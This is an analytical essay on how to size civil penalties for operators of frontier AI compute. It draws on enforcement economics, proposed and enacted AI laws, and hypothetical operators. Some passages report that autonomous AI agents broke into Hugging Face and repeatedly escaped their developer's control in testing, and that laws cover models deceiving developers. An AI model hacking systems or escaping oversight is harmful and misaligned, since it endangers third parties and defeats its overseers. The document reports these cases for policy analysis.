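# Sizing Civil Penalties for Operators of Frontier AI Compute

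## Civil penalties, and the operators they would apply to

A civil penalty is money that a company or person must pay the state for breaking a rule. A regulator or court can impose it without a criminal conviction. Tax offices, environmental agencies, data protection authorities and nuclear safety commissions rely on civil penalties, and legislators have begun to propose them for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, which companies train in data centers on very large numbers of specialized chips. A compute operator is any company that runs a data center or cluster large enough for such training, whether for itself or for customers. Some of these companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year and spend still more on buildings and chips, so a penalty that would deter an ordinary business may do little to deter them.

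### How a civil penalty differs from other sanctions

Courts award damages to whoever suffered a loss and set them by the size of that loss. A company that ignores a safety rule without hurting anyone owes no damages but can still owe a civil penalty, which makes penalties the natural tool for rules that aim to prevent rare accidents. Congress is also considering proposals for damages. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes the AI Agent Accountability Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would create a right to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents.

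A criminal fine requires a prosecution and a conviction, with proof beyond reasonable doubt, and individuals may also go to prison. A civil penalty usually requires a lower standard of proof and never carries a prison term. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, includes criminal sanctions, with sentences of up to 20 years in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The government could also break up companies that violate the ban, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

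Disgorgement requires a company to surrender the profits it earned from a breach, which leaves it roughly where it began. On its own, this gives the company little reason to obey, because it keeps the profits if the breach goes unnoticed and loses only those profits if it is caught.

When a regulator suspends, narrows or withdraws an operator's license, the cost to the company is the business it loses. Export controls can affect data center companies in a similar way. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, on its Entity List, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Exporters need a license to ship controlled American goods to a listed company, and the department usually refuses one, so Megaspeed may lose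 its supply of chips without paying a fine.

### The parts of a penalty

Every civil penalty scheme has to define what counts as one violation, and most cap the penalty for each one. The definition often matters more than the cap. With a cap of $1 million per violation, a company that trains a model illegally for 90 days faces $1 million if the whole run is one violation and $90 million if each day is. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, counts by the day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies with very expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

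Below the cap, adjusting factors raise or lower the penalty. Common factors are how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional, whether the company has breached before, whether it came forward voluntarily, and what it can afford. A bill that Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026 would require operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the agency would first press an operator that had not reported to correct the failure, and could impose a penalty only if no report arrived within six months of the due date. The penalty would depend on the size of the facility and the length of the delay, but the bill contains no dollar amount, so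 the agency would have to set one.

Some laws let an agency impose the penalty by its own order, which the company can then challenge in court, while others require the agency to sue and let a judge set the amount. In the United States, federal penalties normally go to the Treasury, not to the agency that found the violation, and if a company refuses to pay, government lawyers have to go to court to collect. Years can pass between the announcement of a fine and its payment, and an appeal can reduce the amount.

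### Who runs frontier compute

The largest operators are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others and also use it for their own products. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the capital spending of the four largest data center operators at $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) tracks the same companies, puts the quarter at over $210 billion, and collects their plans for the full year. American companies' quarterly figures are normally unaudited, and the plans are the companies' own forecasts.

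| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Plan for the whole of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |

Cloud sales are also large, though smaller than the spending. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that in the same quarter Amazon's cloud division had $46 billion in sales and Google's had $30.71 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in that quarter, and only Microsoft had cash left over. Even so, a $1 billion fine would equal less than half a percent of what Amazon plans to spend on construction and equipment in 2026.

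AI developers with their own clusters are a second group, and their finances change much faster. SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI models, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee in 2027, again according to Finance.ua. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed the most because it published a prospectus for a share sale in the autumn of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), citing the filing, gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A cap based on the previous year's sales would be calculated from $4.59 billion in 2026, although the company took in nearly four times as much in the third quarter alone.

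Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but the loss was mostly bookkeeping. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half of the year came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, and the company paid out no cash for it. The operating result is a better guide to what Anthropic could pay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The 2026 figures are interim, and Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the prospectus is not complete and may change.

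Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, and its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute, total about $895.4 billion. If a penalty applies to whoever runs the data center, Amazon may be fined for a training run that Anthropic ordered and profited from. But the data center operator has the power meters and access logs, and it has less reason to look closely at them if only the developer can be fined. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would make this split between operator and developer universal by barring companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

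Specialist cloud companies rent out AI chips and do little else. CoreWeave (2026), the best known of them, reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Its operating income was $207 million, but net interest of $846 million led to a net loss of $709 million. For the full year it expects revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion and capital spending of $37–39 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). It has about $46.9 billion of debt, and its market value in November was about $31.6 billion, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A $1 billion fine would barely affect Amazon, but it would take most of CoreWeave's adjusted operating income for the year, which the company forecasts at under $1.4 billion.

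Investors set up a single-project company to own one site, borrow the money to build a data center there, lease it to one or a few tenants, and repay the lenders out of the rent. Such companies seldom publish accounts. Before the tenants move in, the company may have billions of dollars of equipment and almost no sales, and its lenders usually hold a claim on the equipment that ranks ahead of a regulator's fine. The company that runs the machines may not even own them. For example, SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

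### A license that does not exist yet

No government appears to license frontier compute facilities as of early December 2026. The accord six technology companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes, and relies mainly on internal and external auditors. The frontier safety bills in Crowell & Moring's survey were still pending in mid-November. Jayapal's charter, which companies would have to renew every ten years, is a framework she has not introduced as a bill. A licensing bill from December 2026 has not become law.

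The closest existing regime to compute licensing is export control on chips. The Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and on November 16 it issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. These controls affect compute operators only through their customers and suppliers, and they do not limit what an American company may train in its own facilities. Penalties for violating a compute license therefore have to be sized by analogy with those for AI developers, companies that handle personal data, nuclear plant owners, and chip exporters.

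### The violations that matter

An unreported training run is the basic violation in any system that limits or tracks large training jobs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several reasons why it is hard to define. Training runs fail midway and restart from an earlier checkpoint, developers use computing power to produce synthetic training data, and future models may go on learning after release. The rules have to settle whether all this counts toward a limit, and companies have an incentive to arrange their work to stay just under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather attach legal duties to companies, for example those whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain sum. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. The measurement problems also affect penalties, because a company can contest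 any fine for exceeding a limit if nobody has settled how to measure the run.

A false report does more damage than a missing one, because an inspector who receives no report knows to ask for it. Jayapal's framework would require executives to sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, so they would personally risk criminal prosecution in addition to any penalty the company might owe.

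Security failures include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the loss of controlled chips, and AI agents that break into other people's systems. A company seldom intends any of these, and its gain is the money it saved on protection. A law's definition of an incident can also exclude such failures. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the bill, an incident would count only if it happened outside structured testing and involved a system on offer to third parties. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

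Refusing an inspection should carry a heavier penalty than an ordinary paperwork violation, because a company that faces only a small fine for refusing can pay it to hide its other violations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a threshold of 10^26 training operations to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would fine violators daily, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more intrusive oversight on November 30, 2026. His outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes, calls for independent evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees. Under such a law, locking a door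 or withholding a password could count as refusing an inspection.

Defying a stop order is the most serious of these violations and the easiest to prove. Under the FRONTIER Act, another pending bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that continues work after such an order cannot plead ignorance or a dispute over measurement, which helps explain why Lieu and Moran set the daily penalty for defiance at ten times the ordinary one.

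### Operators A and B

To compare different laws on the same facts, we apply them to two invented companies. We assume that a government licenses compute operators and limits the size of the training jobs each may run, and we treat euros and dollars as equal.

Operator A has an annual turnover (total sales) of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day. Anthropic's 2026 turnover would be roughly $50 billion if its fourth-quarter sales only matched those of its third quarter. Operator B has an annual turnover of $100 million and has spent $10 billion on compute, like a young company whose site has barely begun to earn revenue. Each runs a training job above its licensed limit for 90 days, does not report it, and gains $500 million, or about $5.6 million a day. Gain means everything the company earns or saves by breaking the rule, including the value of the time it gains.

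The $500 million is an assumed gain from a three-month training run that A's license did not allow. It is probably low for a company of A's size, since it equals less than four days of sales. For B, the same gain equals five years of sales but only 5 percent of what B has spent on compute. The chance that a regulator discovers either run matters as much as the size of the fine.

A legislature that measures companies by their sales will treat one operator as large and another as small, although both did the same thing. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operator B, with total sales of $100 million, would fall outside it. A threshold based on compute spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, could cover B as well.

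## Expected penalty: gain, harm and the chance of detection

A company thinking of breaking a rule can compare what it would gain with what it would lose if the regulator caught it. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) built the modern economics of law enforcement on this comparison. Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. In his theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. He meant it to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it extends easily to a company deciding whether to comply with a license condition.

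The expected penalty for an offense is the size of the penalty multiplied by the detection probability, p, which is the chance that the regulator finds the violation and collects. A company with a 25 percent chance of paying $4 million has an expected penalty of $1 million. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, split p into the chance that the state detects the violator and the chance that the investigation then ends in a fine. If inspectors find half of all violations and half of those cases end in payment, p is 25 percent. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, points out that deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of p, so an inspection program does not deter companies that have not heard of it.

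Becker observed that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could raise p close to 100 percent and set the penalty above the gain, and offenses would almost disappear. He did not recommend this, because inspectors, courts and prisons cost money. He looked for the p and penalty that minimize the total loss to society, which is the harm from offenses (less what offenders gain), plus the cost of catching and convicting offenders, plus the cost of punishment. Fines cost society almost nothing, since the money only changes hands. Becker concluded that a society should tolerate some offenses and that large fines can replace much expensive detection work. Both conclusions look doubtful for compute licenses.

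### Harm divided by p

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard formula, in which the best fine equals the harm divided by p, the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the state catches one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000, which makes the expected penalty $1,000. That penalty deters someone who would gain $700 from the act but not someone who would gain $1,500. On this theory, the state should not want to deter the second person, because the gain exceeds the harm by $500.

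Landes (1983), in *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations*, applied the rule to price-fixing. In his example, a cartel overcharges its customers by $100, destroys another $50 of value by selling less, and costs the state $10 to prosecute. The chance of conviction is one in three, so Landes divides the $160 total by one third and gets a fine of $480. A cartel that also cut its production costs by more than $60 would still form, and he calls that outcome efficient. Under Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 formula, if the state spends the $10 only on cartels it has already caught, it should add that sum without dividing it by the chance of conviction, which lowers the fine to $460. This difference hardly matters for a compute operator, because the cost of a prosecution is tiny compared with a gain of $500 million.

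Becker thought that fines equal to the harm would make court orders against price-fixing unnecessary, because a company would stop on its own whenever the fine exceeded its gain. Under his rule, the fine would not depend on the offender's wealth, so operators A and B would face the same fine for the same training run, although A sells 500 times as much. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher whose work on punishment Becker revived, wanted the fine to be a fixed share of the offender's fortune instead.

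### Gain divided by p, and the break-even probability

Bentham also held that a punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offense. Becker accepts this for offenses whose harm always exceeds the gain, provided that catching offenders costs nothing. The state should then set penalties high enough to deter all such offenses.

A company breaks the rule if its gain, g, is larger than the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the chance of paying the fine and F is its size. To deter the company, F must be larger than g divided by p. In the example above, a fine of $4,000 with a 25 percent chance of paying did not stop the person who would gain $1,500. Stopping them would have taken a fine of more than $6,000.

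The same inequality gives the break-even probability, g divided by F, which is the smallest p at which a given fine works. The figures below are for the $500 million that Operators A and B each gain.

| Fine | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 500% |
| $500 million | 100% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $2 billion | 25% |
| $5 billion | 10% |
| $50 billion | 1% |

A break-even probability above 100 percent means that the fine cannot deter the violation. An operator that gains $500 million and faces a fine of at most $100 million keeps $400 million even if the regulator catches it every time. A legislature can compute the break-even probability from a proposed cap without knowing the actual chance of detection, then ask whether any regulator is likely to catch that share of violations.

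Delay raises the break-even probability. If an operator's money earns 10 percent a year, a $2 billion fine paid five years after the run costs it about $1.24 billion in today's terms, and the break-even probability rises from 25 to 40 percent. Disgorgement, which requires a caught operator to surrender the $500 million as well as pay the fine, lowers the break-even probability. With disgorgement, at a p of 25 percent, the fine has to exceed $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

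### Which rule suits a compute license

The harm rule requires an estimate of the harm, which for an oversized training run is the probability that the run leads to a disaster multiplied by the damage. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the run adds one chance in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million, and with a p of 25 percent the harm rule gives a fine of $400 million. Both operators would then expect to pay $100 million, and both would train. If the run adds one chance in 1,000, the fine is $4 billion and neither would train. A regulator has no record of past disasters to help it choose between those two probabilities, so under the harm rule, whether the fine deters anyone would depend on a guess.

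There is also less reason to tolerate profitable violations under a licensing system. Unlike the polluter in the textbook example, an operator with an unusually valuable run can apply for a higher limit, and the regulator can examine its precautions before the run begins. Skipping the application removes that check, however valuable the run is.

It is also doubtful that the operator's gain should count as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) count it in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, but they acknowledge that other economists object, and that leaving it out would make more deterrence desirable, possibly complete deterrence. Much of the gain from an unlicensed run would be a lead over competitors that respected their own limits, so part of it would be those competitors' loss. Becker held that the state cannot rely on fines alone when the harm exceeds what the offender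 can pay. The harm from a $1 trillion disaster would be many times what either operator could pay.

This favors the gain rule for conditions meant to prevent catastrophe. Its weakness is that the company knows its gain better than the regulator does. A regulator can work out part of the gain from the price of renting the same chips for 90 days and from the contracts the operator signed afterwards, but the value of being three months ahead of a competitor is much harder to estimate. If the regulator assumes half the true gain, the fine will be too small to deter the violation.

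Overestimating the gain does little damage if the condition for the fine is clear. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the state fines only those who neglect it. If p is 25 percent, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution the cheaper choice. A fine of $10,000 has the same effect, because people who take the precaution never pay it. Craswell argues that if companies can be certain of avoiding the penalty by complying, it could in theory rise without limit and their behavior would stay the same. (The legal scholar Robert Cooter would call such a penalty a sanction, as opposed to a price.) A limit on computing operations, with an agreed way of counting them, comes close to giving operators that certainty. A duty to keep "adequate" security does not, so a very large fine for breaching it could push them into precautions that cost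 more than they are worth.

Kaplow (1992), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, argues that even where society would like to stop an act entirely, as with tax evasion, deterring everyone often costs more than it is worth. The argument is much weaker when a regulator has a few dozen data centers to check rather than millions of taxpayers.

The harm rule works well for late reports. Suppose each week of delay costs the regulator $50,000 in rescheduled work. The regulator knows the due date, so p is close to 100 percent and a fine of $50,000 a week needs no multiplier. An operator whose compliance staff are dealing with a fire at the site may reasonably decide to file a week late and pay. The harm rule works only if the delay doesn't hide another violation. If an operator delays a report because it would reveal an unlicensed run, its gain is the gain from the run, and the regulator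 should treat the late report and the run together.

### Large fines in place of inspectors

Polinsky and Shavell's numbers illustrate Becker's case for large fines. If the state raises the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 and cuts inspections until the chance of detection, p, falls from 25 to 10 percent, the expected penalty is still $1,000 and the state saves money. It can repeat this until the fine takes everything the offender owns. The economist Kolm summed up the logic in 1973 as hanging offenders with probability zero, a phrase that Dhami and al-Nowaihi repeat in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (2011). For Operators A and B, a 25 percent chance of a $2 billion fine, a 10 percent chance of $5 billion and a 1 percent chance of $50 billion all have an expected cost of $500 million.

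The state would save little by doing this for compute. Becker was writing about offenses that people commit in very large numbers, and American spending on police, prosecutors and courts exceeded $3 billion in 1965. A compute regulator would watch only a handful of companies. Even an inspection budget of $50 million a year would be only a tenth of the gain from one hidden run.

Limited assets are a more serious obstacle. A $50 billion fine equals a year of Operator A's sales and is five times what Operator B has spent on compute. A company that cannot pay in full (lawyers call it judgment-proof) compares its gain with the most it can lose. If a regulator could recover at most $1 billion from Operator B, p would have to exceed 50 percent to deter it, however large the fine.

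How well a large, rare fine deters a company depends on its attitude to risk. A 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion deters a company that dislikes risk more than a 25 percent chance of losing $2 billion does. The reverse is true for a company that likes risk. Becker noted that judges commonly believed that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. In his model this can only be true if offenders like risk, and he cited two studies of serious crimes in the United States that usually found that certainty did matter more. None of this evidence is about companies. A large cloud company with nervous shareholders may well be cautious, while a start-up that expects to fail unless it catches up with its rivals has much less to lose from a gamble.

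Dhami and al-Nowaihi tested whether Becker's result depends on his theory of choice, which experiments have repeatedly contradicted. They found that combining the severest penalty with the lowest chance of punishment is still the cheapest way to deter under two rival theories. In both theories people give distorted weight to probabilities, and in one they also mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. The proposal therefore probably fails for reasons other than the psychology of risk. But their model allows fines of any size, and they list bankruptcy first among the practical reasons a huge fine might fail.

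If every violation carries the largest possible fine, the fines give an operator no reason to choose a lesser violation over a worse one. Landes mentions this problem, which economists call marginal deterrence. Suppose every violation, from an unreported run to defiance of a stop order, carries a $5 billion fine. Once Operator A has started an unreported run, it risks nothing more by falsifying its logs, refusing entry to inspectors, or continuing after a stop order. The fine for the unreported run has to be low enough that worse violations can carry larger fines.

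Very large fines are also hard to impose. Becker conceded that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, and Polinsky and Shavell expect violators to resist more as the fine grows, for instance by hiding assets. If inspectors detect half of all hidden runs and 80 percent of those cases end in a $2 billion payment, the expected penalty is $800 million. If the law doubles the fine but only 40 percent of those cases end in payment, the expected penalty is still $800 million, and the state has paid for longer trials. A higher fine deters more only if the chance of having to pay it doesn't fall enough to cancel the increase.

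Wrongful fines do the most damage when fines are large and detection is rare. A regulator that miscounts a restarted training run, for example, may fine an operator that stayed within its limit. If honest operators face a 1 percent chance of this, and the regulator catches only 1 percent of violators, a $50 billion fine costs both groups $500 million on average. The fine then does not deter violations, because obeying the rule does not reduce the expected penalty. With a $2 billion fine and a 50 percent chance of detection, the same error rate costs an honest operator $20 million on average and a violator $1 billion.

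### Violators who change their own p

Dividing the gain or the harm by a single p assumes that p is the same whatever the company does. Craswell works through a case in which p depends on what the company does. A company runs a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would cause $6 million of damage, and it could change its operations to reduce that damage to $5 million. The change is worth $10,000 to society, 1 percent of the $1 million difference. If the company has to pay for one leak in four with or without the change, the change saves it only $2,500, and courts would have to multiply the damages by four to give it the right incentive.

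Suppose that regulators and courts also go easier on careful firms, so that the change cuts p from 25 to 10 percent. The firm's expected payment drops from $15,000 to $5,000 without any multiplier, and the $10,000 it saves is exactly what the change is worth to society. If courts still multiplied by four, the firm would save $40,000 and have reason to spend up to that much on a change worth $10,000. Courts could avoid this by calculating a multiplier for each firm, but then the careless firm would pay $24 million and the careful firm $50 million, because the careful one is harder to catch. Craswell concludes that the multiplier is almost never necessary for the right amount of deterrence, and that fines well below harm divided by p can often achieve the same result.

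His objection applies best to security failures, where an operator can reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it. Better security makes a theft less likely, and it makes a penalty less likely if a theft does happen, because the operator can show the regulator the precautions it took. Since the operator already has both incentives to improve security, a regulator that also multiplied the fine by four could easily set it too high.

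With a hidden training run, p also depends on the operator's conduct, but here worse conduct lowers it. Suppose the regulator would catch 40 percent of runs that an operator simply fails to report. A fine of $1.5 billion is then enough, because the expected penalty of $600 million exceeds the $500 million gain. But if Operator A spends $20 million on disguising the run as ordinary customer work, and this cuts p to 10 percent, it expects to lose only $170 million in all. To deter the disguised run, the fine has to exceed $4.8 billion, which is the gain less the cost of the disguise, divided by 10 percent. A rule against hidden runs should therefore use the lowest p that an operator can achieve by hiding. Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 paper also notes that a higher fine gives violators more reason to conceal, so raising it may even reduce the expected penalty. A separate and heavier fine for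 concealment addresses the problem more directly than a higher fine for every unreported run.

An operator can do little to hide a late filing, because the regulator knows the due date and can see that no report has arrived. The probability of detection, p, therefore stays near 100 percent, and neither Craswell's objection nor the multiplier applies.

Companies also differ in how easy they are to catch before they make any effort to hide. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, show that Becker's argument for the largest possible fine is sure to hold only if the authority knows how hard each offender is to catch before investigating. If it learns this only afterwards, or never, a smaller fine may be better. Suppose half of all compute operators rent machines to many outside customers, and the regulator would catch 50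 percent of their violations. The other half use their machines only for themselves, and the regulator would catch 10 percent. The average chance of detection is 30 percent, and a fine based on that average, about $1.67 billion, more than deters the first half but does not deter the second. Deterring everyone takes more than $5 billion, and an operator that is easy to catch would then face an expected penalty of five times its gain.

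The same fine can also burden companies very differently. A $1 billion fine is about a week of sales for Operator A and ten years of sales for Operator B. *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment*, an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, shows that when the burden differs, a penalty may deter some violators too much and others too little. It also finds that a higher probability of detection can work better than a large fine.

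### How large p might be

Nobody has measured p, the chance of detection, for violations of compute licenses. Price-fixing cartels, which companies also run in secret and for large profits, are the nearest comparison, but researchers can examine only the cartels that the authorities found. The others were presumably better hidden, so an estimate of p based on known cases is likely to be too high.

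If the chance of detecting a hidden training run were 20 percent, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion. The required fine also depends on how long the regulator can keep looking. If the chance of discovery were 15 percent a year, it would be only about 4 percent during a 90-day run, and the fine would have to be nearly $13 billion. If the evidence survives and the regulator can still bring a case five years later, the chance rises to about 56 percent, and a $900 million fine is enough. Requiring operators to keep power and job records for five years could therefore deter as much as a fourteenfold increase in the fine.

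Cartels are an imperfect guide to the chance of detecting an unlawful training run. A cartel's customers may notice the overcharge and complain, and many competition authorities waive the fine for the first member to confess. A training run has no overcharged customers, but it uses a great deal of electricity in a known place for weeks, while a cartel may leave no trace beyond a few conversations.

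### Meters, audits and whistleblowers

Becker expected better detection technology to reduce the need for severe punishment, and he thought this might explain why punishments had become milder as policing improved. If a compute operator gains $500 million from a violation, each doubling of the chance of detection, p, halves the fine needed to deter it.

A large training job keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so a regulator can compare the electricity a site draws with the jobs the operator has reported. A meter alone cannot show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, but auditors can narrow that down by checking the power readings against job schedules, customer bills and how the machines were connected. The engineers who run a large training job know what it is for, and any of them may report it, particularly if the law protects them from dismissal and offers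 a reward.

Suppose that tips from employees would reveal 20 percent of hidden runs, meter comparisons 30 percent and audits 25 percent, and that each works independently. The probability that all three miss a run is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 42 percent, so p is 58 percent. The fine has to exceed $2.5 billion with tips alone, but only about $860 million with all three.

The assumption of independence matters for Operator B because the regulator can recover at most $1 billion from it and can deter it only if p is above 50 percent. If the auditors rely on the same falsified records that fooled the meter comparison, their work adds nothing, p drops to 44 percent, and the run is profitable. The regulator can make it harder for one set of false records to defeat both checks by getting its readings directly from the electricity supplier and letting auditors question staff without a manager in the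 room.

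## Fixed caps per violation and per transaction

The fines that would deter Operators A and B run to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a regulator can impose them only if the law allows sums that large. The simplest limit is a fixed cap, a legal maximum that a company can owe for one violation. Fixed caps are easy to write, and a court can apply them without the company's accounts or an estimate of its gain. A company can look up the maximum fine for a breach in advance, so it cannot complain later that it had no warning. Congress has set a fixed cap for nuclear plants too.

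A low cap may also make a law easier to pass. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first frontier AI bill as too burdensome for developers. Senator Scott Wiener then introduced a narrower one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). New York's legislature replaced an earlier version of its law that had far higher caps. At the signing of the Illinois law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning step, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

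### Three state laws for AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. All three apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York count affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot avoid these duties by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

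None of the three laws covers a compute operator that only rents out chips, because it does not train the model. Under the RAISE Act, a developer may argue that someone else, such as its cloud provider, was responsible for a harm, but New York could not fine the provider under the act.

*California § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a safety incident, or does not follow its own frontier AI framework (the document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as publishing a report with each new model, but the penalty does not apply to them.

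New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists almost the same breaches and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also charge large developers $1,000 for each day they operate without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's owners and contacts. The office must hold a hearing first but does not need to go to court. A full year of these charges comes to $365,000, which Operator A earns in about four minutes.

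Illinois copied New York's amounts, and its attorney general also has sole power to sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028, and a developer that fails to obtain one can also owe a penalty, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The audit is probably a stronger deterrent than the $3 million cap. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. A report filed on the tenth day therefore breaks the law in Illinois and New York but not in California.

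No attorney general appears to have sought a penalty under any of these laws by early December 2026. The nearest case is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 16 lawsuit against OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, and an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging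 Face Hack* (2026)).

Narrow definitions can make the incident clauses hard to apply to model theft. Under the RAISE Act, stolen model weights or a loss of control count as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A compute operator that let a thief copy a client's model would usually have no incident to report.

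### What counts as one violation

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, a four-hundredth of SB 53's cap, but the total could still be very large. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control is one violation, 80 would come to $200,000. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the users of its services. If the court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Bonta's office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A company that withholds records can therefore reduce the number of violations counted against it as well as the chance of detection.

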